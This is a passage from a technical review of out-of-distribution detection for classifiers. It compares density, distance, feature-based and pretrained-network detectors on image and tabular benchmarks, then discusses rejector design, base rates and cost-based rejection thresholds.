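| Faces / SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
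| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Clothing / digits | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits / clothing | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each of the older corrections helps on some pairs and hurts on others. When digits are the familiar class, raw likelihood works almost perfectly, but the ratio ranks most clothing as more familiar than digits. Raw likelihood from a flow trained on clothing also detects digits well here, whereas Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN ranked almost all digits as more familiar than clothing. Whether raw likelihood fails therefore depends on the model as well as the images.

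SPEM performs well on all ten pairs, but the similarity that sets its noise level does at least as well by itself on nine of them. The flow adds almost nothing to these results, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats similarity.

Three tests checked whether the flow can help when similarity is a poor guide. They replaced the similarity score with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images. These numbers alone scored about 0.76, and SPEM scored between 0.78 and 0.82. But SVHN was the familiar collection in all three tests, and raw likelihood without any noise scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so the noise destroyed most of what the flow could contribute.

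A variant of SPEM discards the image and gives the flow only random noise, with its strength set by similarity. It did about as well as SPEM, with an AUROC of 0.994 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Kim and Yoon take this as evidence that entropy, more than content, determines the likelihood. A simpler interpretation is that the flow converts the similarity into another number, since stronger noise gets a lower likelihood.

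Changes that leave entropy nearly the same remain difficult to detect. With ordinary digits as the familiar class, SPEM scored above 0.96 for eleven kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, but only 0.62 for rotated digits and 0.70 for shifted ones. Similarity alone scored about as low on rotated digits.

### Why tables of measurements rarely show the effect

Many detectors work on tables, where each input is a row of measurements, rather than images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a simple flow on all 47 tables in a standard benchmark. They trained it on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and the anomalies. They compared it with 13 other detectors, including an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine, and chose one configuration per detector for all the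 tables.

The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the next best detector had 0.836. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one table, of yeast proteins, where it got 0.465. Eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, and the best reached only 0.63, so the table seems hard for any method.

Kim and colleagues count a result as counterintuitive only if most other detectors beat the flow and each of those detectors beats it by more than a set margin. No table met this definition at margins from 0.3 to 0.6, or even at 0.002. But a single detector that barely beats the flow is enough to rule a table out. The flow's scores are stronger evidence, since they fell below 0.6 on only five of the 47 tables.

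One proposed reason is that tables have fewer features than images. If features are independent and novel inputs have lower entropy in each, the total entropy difference grows in proportion to the number of features. Kim and colleagues tested this by reducing images to fewer, roughly independent components. When CIFAR-100 (photographs similar to CIFAR-10) was the familiar class and house numbers were the novel one, going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349. With the roles reversed, the same reduction lowered it from 0.993 to 0.862.

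Even with 30 components, the flow still ranked most house numbers as more familiar. The Gaussian example suggests that having few features isn't enough to prevent this. If outliers have half the standard deviation of the class, the exact density of the class gets an AUROC of 0.30 with one feature and only 0.02 with ten. Anomalies in tables probably cause less trouble mainly because they are seldom more concentrated than the normal rows.

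The other proposed reason is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions in which each dataset varies, as a share of its total dimensions. The share was 0.4% for CIFAR-10 (11 of 3,072), 42% for a table of satellite measurements and 81% for a table of waveforms. Three-quarters of the 28 tables where the flow did not finish in the top two had a share below 40%, but that figure means little without the corresponding one for the 19 tables where the flow did better.

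These results make a density a reasonable choice for a table with tens of measurements, especially if faults tend to produce extreme or erratic readings. But a density threshold would accept the outliers produced by a sensor that fails by sending a constant, average value.

### Checking the parts of a density

The point with one coordinate at 31.6 has a typical overall density, but the density of that coordinate alone is far too low for a familiar input. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use such partial densities to test whether a batch of inputs is novel.

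A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated distribution from simple ones. Each input node describes a single variable. Product nodes multiply distributions of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same group. The last node, the root, gives the likelihood of the whole input. The new method records the likelihoods at many nodes, averages each over the batch, and measures how far the list of averages is from the list expected under the circuit. Because of the circuit's structure, the method can compute the expected values and their variation exactly, so it needs no held-out examples to set the threshold.

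Bhumika K and colleagues tested the method on five tables, treating one class as familiar and each of the others in turn as novel. They set the threshold so that the method rejected 5% of familiar batches.

| Batch size | Novel batches rejected, many nodes | Novel batches rejected, root only | Familiar batches rejected, many nodes | Familiar batches rejected, root only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
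| 10 | 71.6% | 27.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 54.2% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 77.4% | 17.8% | 44.6% |

Using many nodes helps a lot with batches of ten or more, but for a single input the method does hardly better than chance. An operator could use it to detect that this week's inputs have changed, but not to decide which of them to reject. It can also identify the variables that changed. When the familiar class was the digit 0 and the batch contained 8s, the nodes with the largest differences covered the centre of the image, where an 8 has strokes and a 0 has none.

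False rejections increase with batch size because the circuit doesn't describe the familiar class perfectly. When the researchers drew familiar batches from the circuit itself, the method rejected only 6% to 7% of them at batch sizes from 10 to 1,000. It rejected 17.8% of familiar batches of 1,000 real handwritten digits when the images were reduced to 7 by 7 black-and-white pixels, and 82.3% at the full 28 by 28 pixels.

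## Measuring novelty inside a trained neural network

Distances and densities both depend on how inputs are described, and raw pixels are a poor description. Shifting a photograph by two pixels changes most of its numbers but not what it shows. Most current detectors for images therefore work on the features of a trained classifier. The penultimate layer of the network, just before the output, reduces each image to a list of features (512 numbers in ResNet-18, a common image classifier). The output layer turns the features into a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

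P(k|x) = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r).

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

### Confidence far from the data

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), rejects an input if the network's highest softmax probability is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. It applies Chow's rule to novelty detection, so it only compares the known classes with each other.

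*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in many networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

1. Each unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, so the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is linear within each.
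2. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. Beyond some α, the line stays in a single region forever.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. Unless two classes tie for the largest v_k·x, the lead of the top class grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of the top class approaches 1.

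The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region. Ties then occur only in a negligible set of directions.

If there are two classes and the top class's logit lead grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 99.3% ten units beyond the point where the logits are equal, and 99.995% at twenty units. Dividing all logits by 10, a common way to make a network less confident, only makes the distance needed to reach the same confidence ten times as large.

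The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be moved outward forever. Hein and colleagues say that the same technique can still be used to find images that the network classifies with high confidence.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training example xᵢ. Far from all examples, every logit is close to zero, so every class gets a probability close to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away the input must be for this to happen. For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is 2.2 units from the nearest example. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in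 Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network, which provably becomes more probable than the known classes far from the data. Both methods help with distant inputs, but neither ensures that the network rejects an unfamiliar object whose features lie close to those of a known class.

### Normal distributions fitted to the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a normal distribution to the features h(x) of each class. Every class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

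min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Their reason for expecting normal distributions comes from Bayes' rule. Apart from a constant, the log density of class c is

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h.

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the posterior. The remaining terms are linear in the features, as in an output layer followed by softmax. Normal features would therefore lead to a softmax classifier, but many other distributions lead to the same posteriors, so a trained softmax classifier need not have normal features. The term that cancels grows with distance from the data, and the Mahalanobis score detects novelty because it keeps this term.

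In 2018 tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect house numbers from SVHN while rejecting 5% of familiar images. Softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Two additions raised this to 96%, a larger gain than the one from replacing softmax confidence with a density-based measure. One addition changes each image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which separates familiar from unfamiliar images better. The other combines distances from several layers, using weights learned from validation examples.

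### Distance to the k-th nearest example

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on the features of a trained network, and every class failed it. They proposed a score that doesn't assume any particular distribution:

1. Compute the features of every training image and divide each feature vector by its length.
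2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Measure the distance r_k from the new image to its k-th nearest training image.
4. Reject the image if r_k is above a threshold, usually set so that 95% of familiar images pass.

A small r_k means many examples lie nearby. If V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions and there are n examples, the density near the input is roughly k/(nV r_k^m). A threshold on r_k is therefore a threshold on an estimated density, and Sun and colleagues describe their method as estimating a level set.

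When k = 1, however, the rule is also a domain description. It accepts any input inside the union of balls of a preset radius around the examples, and duplicate examples don't change that union. With the four earlier examples (1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3) and a threshold of 0.8, an input at 2.8 is 0.5 from its nearest example, so the rule accepts it when k = 1. When k = 2, the rule rejects the input because the second-nearest example is 1.3 away, but a second copy of 2.3 would reduce that distance to 0.5 and the rule would accept the input.

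Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. If a rare breed of cat had only 30 training images, the 50th nearest neighbour of a new image of that breed would always be an image of something else, however typical the cat was of its breed. With k this large, the method is density-based for rare members of a class, because their scores depend on how many similar images are in the training set.

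In the 2022 CIFAR-10 tests, at a false rejection rate of 5%, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29% of outliers on average, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance and 58% for softmax confidence. Training the network to place images of the same class close together reduced the nearest-neighbour figure to 11%. A Mahalanobis method on the same retrained network accepted 17%, so retraining helped more than the choice between the two scores.

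### A network that learns its own sphere

Lee, Sun and their colleagues take features from a network trained to tell classes apart. Deep SVDD trains a network only to describe one class. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replace the kernel in SVDD with a network φ that has weights W, and minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_l‖²,

where c is a fixed centre and the second sum keeps the weights of each layer l small. The novelty score of an input is its squared distance from c. A second version also learns a radius and penalises only the examples outside the sphere.

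The network can reach the lowest possible distance by ignoring its input. If every image maps to c, the average distance is zero, and so is the novelty score of every outlier. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify three ways it can happen:

- If training can move the centre, it can set all weights to zero and put c at the network's constant output.
- If a layer adds a learned constant (a bias), the network can set that layer's weights to zero and use the constant to produce c.
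- If a unit's output has an upper limit, large weights can push it to that limit for every input, and it then acts as a bias.

Deep SVDD can collapse, meaning that the network gives the same output for every input. To prevent this, before training it fixes the centre c at the network's average output, and it uses networks without biases or bounded units. These rules exclude many otherwise useful networks. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) drops them and gives the network a second task that a network with constant output cannot do, such as learning random labels for the training images. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as a weakness of Deep SVDD, along with its use of rules of thumb to set the centre and radius.

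Learning the features helped on two of the three original image collections. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Ruff and colleagues trained on one class at a time and treated the other nine as outliers. On the digits, the AUROC averaged over the ten classes was 0.95 for Deep SVDD, 0.91 for kernel SVDD and 0.87 for a Parzen estimate. On CIFAR-10, all three methods averaged 0.65. The Parzen estimate was ahead on deer, frogs and trucks, where the overall layout of colours is a strong clue to the class. In the third test, the training class was stop signs, and the outliers were 20 stop signs that the researchers had altered to mislead a classifier. The AUROC was 0.80 for Deep SVDD, 0.68 for kernel SVDD and 0.61 for the Parzen estimate.

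Deep SVDD draws a boundary, but it isn't strictly domain-based. It minimises an average over the examples, so a common kind of image influences the network more than a rare one. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, show how close it is to a density estimate. They take a normalizing flow whose stretching term is the same for every input, and let its outputs follow a normal distribution with mean c and variance ½ in each direction. Maximising the likelihood then means minimising

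average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² − ln |det J|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ. The first term is Deep SVDD's objective and the second prevents collapse. With a single feature of variance v and a network that only multiplies it by s, the expression is s²v − ln s. The first term alone is smallest at s = 0, which is collapse. With both terms the best s² is 1/(2v), which gives the outputs a variance of ½.

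The drawback of this protection is that a flow must be invertible, so it cannot discard irrelevant detail, even though discarding it was a major reason for learning features. In the experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a flow with constant stretching still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it was trained on. Abu Zaid and colleagues report consistent gains from using such flows in three existing product-inspection systems, which apply flows to the features of pretrained networks rather than to raw pixels.

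### Boxes around the activations

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more purely domain-based method. It divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. These ranges form a box. For a new image, the method counts how many features fall outside their range in the best-fitting box of the predicted class. A second version measures how far outside they fall, and a third combines the scores for several classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

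The method monitors features from the penultimate layer and from earlier layers that scan the image for local patterns. For each pattern, it records the weakest and strongest responses and the share of the image where the pattern is active.

Only the extremes of a cluster determine its box, so a thousand more ordinary cat pictures inside the box would not move its sides, but a single mislabelled picture could, as with the union of balls. Yahiaoui and colleagues mention that one can leave out training images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about, which makes the domain depend on the classifier's judgement again.

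| Score | How training frequencies affect it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | through the borders between classes | neither |
| Mahalanobis distance | through the means and the covariance | density |
| k-th nearest neighbour | not at all if k = 1, strongly if k is large | domain to density |
| Deep SVDD | through the average distance during training | between the two |
| Bounding boxes | hardly, apart from the clustering | domain |

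### Current results for near and far outliers

OpenOOD is a benchmark for comparing detectors on the same data. It separates near outliers, which resemble the known classes in meaning or appearance, from far outliers, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). When the known classes come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs are near outliers and handwritten digits are far outliers.

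The table gives the AUROC that Yahiaoui and colleagues reported in 2026 for ResNet classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all training images from the Mahalanobis distance, much as a likelihood ratio removes the background. SCALE rescales the network's activations before computing a score from the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
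|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Bounding boxes (distance, combined) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| SCALE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

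The boxes do very well on far outliers, although SCALE beats them on ImageNet. On near outliers, the plain Mahalanobis distance does badly for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the other five scores are closer together than on far outliers. For CIFAR-100, those five, which include softmax confidence, are within 0.01 of each other. A score with an AUROC of 0.8 can still accept most near outliers. At a false rejection rate of 5% on ImageNet, SCALE accepts 60% of near outliers and the boxes accept 68%, compared with 17% and 23% of far outliers.

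Changing the network can matter more than changing the score. The plain Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.55 on near outliers for ImageNet with the ResNet, and 0.79 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The boxes reach 0.82 with the same transformer and outliers.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why the Mahalanobis distance works on some networks and fails on others. If the feature vectors of a class were normally distributed in a thousand or so dimensions, their lengths would hardly vary. In the networks where the method fails, the lengths vary a lot within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors then get small distances whether or not they are familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce weak activations, so the method treats them as familiar. This happens for much the same reason that the centre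 of a high-dimensional normal distribution has the highest density even though almost no samples fall near it.

To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the normal distributions. Of 17 types of simple artificial image, the detector had failed to reject 10 reliably on a network called SwinV2-B, and this change reduced that number to zero. The next table gives the percentage of outliers that the same network accepts at a false rejection rate of 5%. NINCO and SSB-hard are near outliers for ImageNet, while Textures and iNaturalist (photographs of wild species) are far outliers.

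| Score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.2 | 82.3 | 35.4 | 6.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2 | 81.4 | 41.5 | 3.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 31.3 | 62.0 | 28.7 | 1.6 |

Across 44 ImageNet networks and five collections of near and far outliers, normalisation reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. The normalised Mahalanobis distance beat the nearest-neighbour score on all 44 networks. Sun and colleagues had normalised the features for the nearest-neighbour score, which may explain part of its earlier lead over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. But near outliers remain hard to reject even with normalisation. On SSB-hard, the best score for SwinV2-B uses only the logits, and it still accepts 47.8% of the outliers.

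Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. Müller and Hein note that most of the OpenOOD outlier collections for ImageNet contain some pictures of ImageNet classes, which a good detector should accept. The improvement from normalisation is larger on NINCO, which has been cleaned of such pictures.

### Do the features register what is new?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix the main problem. Distance in feature space measures whether an input produces unusual features, and softmax confidence measures uncertainty about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from another source. Training a network to separate known classes doesn't reward it for keeping information that is irrelevant to that task.

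If a network tells apples from pears by how elongated they are, a billiard ball has the features of an apple. No distance or density computed from elongation can reject it, however many apples the network has seen. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a real network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

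They separate two kinds of error. One is indistinguishable features, where familiar and unfamiliar images overlap in feature space. To measure this overlap, they trained a linear classifier on features from both sets of images. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it does not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this classifier made many mistakes on difficult collections.

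Irrelevant features can hide the difference between outliers and a known class. Suppose a class has 100 independent standard normal features, and outliers differ only in the first, which has a mean of 4 instead of 0. Using that feature alone, the squared distance from the class mean has an AUROC of about 0.995. Using all 100, the squared distance averages 116 for outliers and 100 for the class, but the class's distances have a standard deviation of 14, and the AUROC falls to about 0.77. Li and colleagues found the same effect in ImageNet networks. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But they had to use the outliers to find those directions, and the best directions for one outlier collection made detection worse on others.

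A more accurate density estimate does not necessarily improve outlier detection. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the density model described familiar images less accurately but became steadily better at detecting outliers. This is a problem for the density-based argument that a better estimate should give a better boundary.

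Softmax confidence also fails on some outliers. Networks trained on ImageNet label many pictures of striped textures with high confidence, and scores based on the logits detect these pictures about as well as guessing. A popular alternative is to measure disagreement among several networks. But disagreement reflects a lack of training data, so with enough training images from the known classes, the networks would agree even on outliers. In a small test on recognising airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made this kind of detector worse.

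The argument is convincing about what training does not guarantee, but the claim that the measured errors are irreducible is too strong. A linear classifier can only separate inputs with a flat boundary, so a classifier with a curved boundary might do better on the same features. The test also uses only the penultimate layer. Earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues and Yahiaoui and colleagues both use, may keep details that the penultimate layer discards. A network that separates a thousand classes needs many more features than one that separates three, so the overlap between dogs and cats is weak evidence of how common such failures are in large classifiers. The low error on iNaturalist shows that features learned for known classes often do distinguish novel inputs, although the results on near outliers fit the criticism much better.

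### Features from large pretrained networks

One reply is to use features from a network that wasn't trained only on the known classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several large pretrained networks, with ImageNet as the familiar collection. Without further training, DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, beat the others by a wide margin when combined with a nearest-neighbour score. Training it further on the ImageNet classes made detection worse on three of the four outlier collections. This supports both the criticism and the reply, because learning to separate the known classes seems to have removed information that helped detect outliers.

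Broader training also helps networks that do learn the known classes. Müller and Hein tested a large ConvNeXtV2 network with and without earlier training on ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes. Using normalised Mahalanobis distances, the network accepted 18.4% of NINCO outliers with the earlier training and 43.0% without it.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and compares each image with texts that do not describe the known classes. With ImageNet as the known classes, this method has an AUROC of 0.84 on NINCO and 0.97 on Textures. At a false rejection rate of 5%, it still accepts 61% of the NINCO outliers, so large-scale pretraining alone does not make near outliers easy to detect.

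Li and colleagues accept that pretraining helps but point out that it may have included the supposedly unseen classes. One of their test collections, ImageNet-OOD, consists of pictures from ImageNet-21k, and detection improves sharply in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. This is a real benefit if the outliers met in use also appear in large image collections, but it is weaker evidence about a new kind of machine fault or a disease that nobody has photographed. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, the linear classifier trained on both kinds of image had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score did considerably worse.

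### Training with example outliers

The other main reply is to show the network some outliers during training. Outlier exposure adds a term to the usual objective:

average loss on familiar images + α × average loss on outliers,

where the correct answer for an outlier is an equal probability for every known class. The network learns to be unsure about such images, so softmax confidence becomes a better novelty score.

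The designer has to decide where the outliers come from. Hein and colleagues used artificial noise, partly made by shuffling the pixels of training images, so they did not have to guess which objects might turn up. After ordinary training on noise, the network still made confident predictions on images close to the noise images, so they searched around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that. This also lowered the confidence on unrelated image collections, although none of them looks like noise.

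Real outliers can be more informative, but the benefit depends on how closely they resemble the outliers that appear after training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using pictures of other objects as outliers. Detection improved on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The network also became less accurate on the known classes, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% when the known objects appeared in a different style or with added noise or blur. These images still belonged to known classes, but training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of unusual pictures.

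*RankOOD* (2025) detects outliers from the order in which a network ranks the known classes, without training on outliers. It beat every outlier-exposure method in its comparison on far outliers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Its AUROC on far outliers for CIFAR-100 was 0.84.

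## What rejection gains and costs in a deployed system

The value of rejection in a deployed system depends on the detector's accuracy, how often novel inputs turn up, and what someone decides to do with the inputs it rejects.

### Three ways to attach a rejector

Hendrickx and colleagues call the component that rejects inputs a rejector, and distinguish three ways of combining it with a classifier.

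A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that medical systems need one because a disease probability computed for an irrelevant image can disrupt clinical work. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* describes such a rejector for radiotherapy. The rejector learns only from normal scans and checks each new scan before the rest of the planning software uses it.

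Designers can add a separate rejector to any classifier, including one that somebody else built. The rejector saves computation, because the classifier never runs on rejected inputs, and it makes clear why a prediction is missing. But it doesn't take the classifier's mistakes into account, so designers use it mostly to reject novel inputs.

A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output. Benso, Di Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Building gene expression profile classifiers with a simple and efficient rejection option*, describe one for telling blood diseases apart from the activity of a patient's genes. It compares the two highest class probabilities with three thresholds. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.8 and a minimum lead of 0.3:

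1. If the highest probability is below 0.4, the system rejects the sample.
2. If it is above 0.8, the system accepts the label.
3. In between, the system accepts the label if it leads the runner-up by more than 0.3.
4. Otherwise, the system reports "uncertain" if the runner-up is also above 0.4, and rejects the sample if it is not.

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45 for two diseases give an "uncertain" result, while 0.5 and 0.25 give a rejection. The distinction is useful because an uncertain result leaves two diseases that a further test could tell apart. To set the thresholds without samples of unknown diseases, Benso and colleagues left out one known disease at a time and treated its samples as unknown. Their rules beat most of the one-class classifiers they tried.

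A dependent rejector can handle ambiguity, but its reliability depends on the quality of the output it uses. The detector in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) works only if another model has already marked a tumour on the scan. If that model marks nothing, the scan needs an independent check.

An integrated rejector is part of the classifier, which learns to label and reject together. Laroui, Descombes and colleagues (2020), in *How to define a rejection class based on model learning?*, estimate a density for each class and set its threshold using the other classes. They designed the method for microscope images of a fungus treated with antifungal compounds, where a new compound may change the fungus in a way nobody has seen. In one version, they choose the threshold that makes the number of rejected class members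 as close as possible to the number of accepted examples from other classes. Classes with close neighbours therefore get stricter thresholds than isolated classes. This reduces confusion between known classes, but the classifier could accept inputs from a novel class that appears near an isolated one.

Training the classifier and the rejector together can improve both, since the classifier need not fit examples that the system will reject. However, it requires a special training algorithm, and changing the rejection rate may mean retraining. With a separate or dependent rejector, designers can usually change the rate by moving a threshold, although the two stages still affect each other's results.

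### What happens to a rejected input

The most common next step is for a person to decide. This helps if the person has information the classifier lacks, or can take longer over the case. A fallback rule takes less work. For example, a screening programme may refer every patient whose photograph the software can't read. A new measurement can remove the cause of the rejection, as when a nurse retakes a blurred photograph. A machine can also stop if stopping is safe, as it usually is for a factory robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

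*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI systems for use in companies, points out that a deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases. It therefore evaluates the system and its human reviewers together. A classifier that passes its hardest 10% of cases to an overworked reviewer may have a very low error rate on the other 90% while the service as a whole gets worse.

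### Why most rejections can be false alarms

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 0.1% are novel, and its detector rejects 95% of novel inputs at a false rejection rate of 5%. It rejects 950 of the 1,000 novel inputs and 49,950 of the 999,000 genuine ones. Someone reviewing the rejected inputs therefore sees about 53 genuine inputs for every novel one.

The same detector gives very different results when novel inputs are more common.

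| Share of inputs that are novel | Novel inputs stopped | Genuine inputs stopped | Novel share of rejected inputs | Novel share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 855,000 | 5,000 | 99.4% | 32% |

The last row resembles plankton monitoring. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) reports that noise makes up the vast majority of the pictures. Almost every rejection is then correct, but nearly a third of the accepted images are still noise.

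The AUROC is the same in all four rows because it doesn't depend on how common outliers are. In the first row, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, with the detection rate unchanged, for half of the rejected inputs to be novel.

The detector in this example is also better than many real ones. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, tested detectors on four collections of medical images, with some diseases or tissue types left out of training. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the best existing detector accepted 72.6% of the outliers on average. With the same error rates on the million inputs, it would reject 274 novel ones and the same 49,950 genuine ones.

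Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop paying attention. *From Algorithm to Bedside* discusses this alarm fatigue and describes a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At one large hospital, the model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

### How costs set the threshold

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rejection rule when the distributions and costs are known. Let π be the share of novel inputs, and let g(x) be the density of x among novel inputs divided by its density among genuine ones. Let r(x) be the expected loss from labelling x if it is genuine. Rejecting a genuine input costs a, labelling a novel one costs b, and rejecting a novel one costs c. The system should reject x if

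r(x) + (b − c) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > a.

This follows from comparing the expected cost of labelling x with that of rejecting it. The first term handles ambiguity and the second handles novelty. Without novel inputs, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. For example, suppose that rejecting a genuine input costs 1, labelling a novel one costs 100 more than rejecting it, and 0.1% of inputs are novel. If r(x) is negligible, the system should reject x when g(x) is above about 10, meaning that x is at least about ten times as typical of novel inputs as of genuine ones.

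To see how this affects the false rejection rate, suppose novelty scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for genuine inputs and 3.29 for novel ones. A threshold of 1.645 then gives the earlier rates of 95% and 5%. The table shows the best threshold for three costs, still with a million inputs and a cost of 1 per false rejection.

| Extra cost of labelling a novel input | Best false rejection rate | Novel inputs stopped | Genuine inputs stopped | Net saving | Net saving at 5% |
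|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23% | 676 | 2,300 | 11,200 | −31,000 |
| 100 | 0.95% | 828 | 9,500 | 73,000 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 950 | 50,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |

The usual benchmark setting of 5% is best here only if missing a novel input is about a thousand times as harmful as a false rejection. If it is 20 times as harmful, that setting is worse than never rejecting anything.

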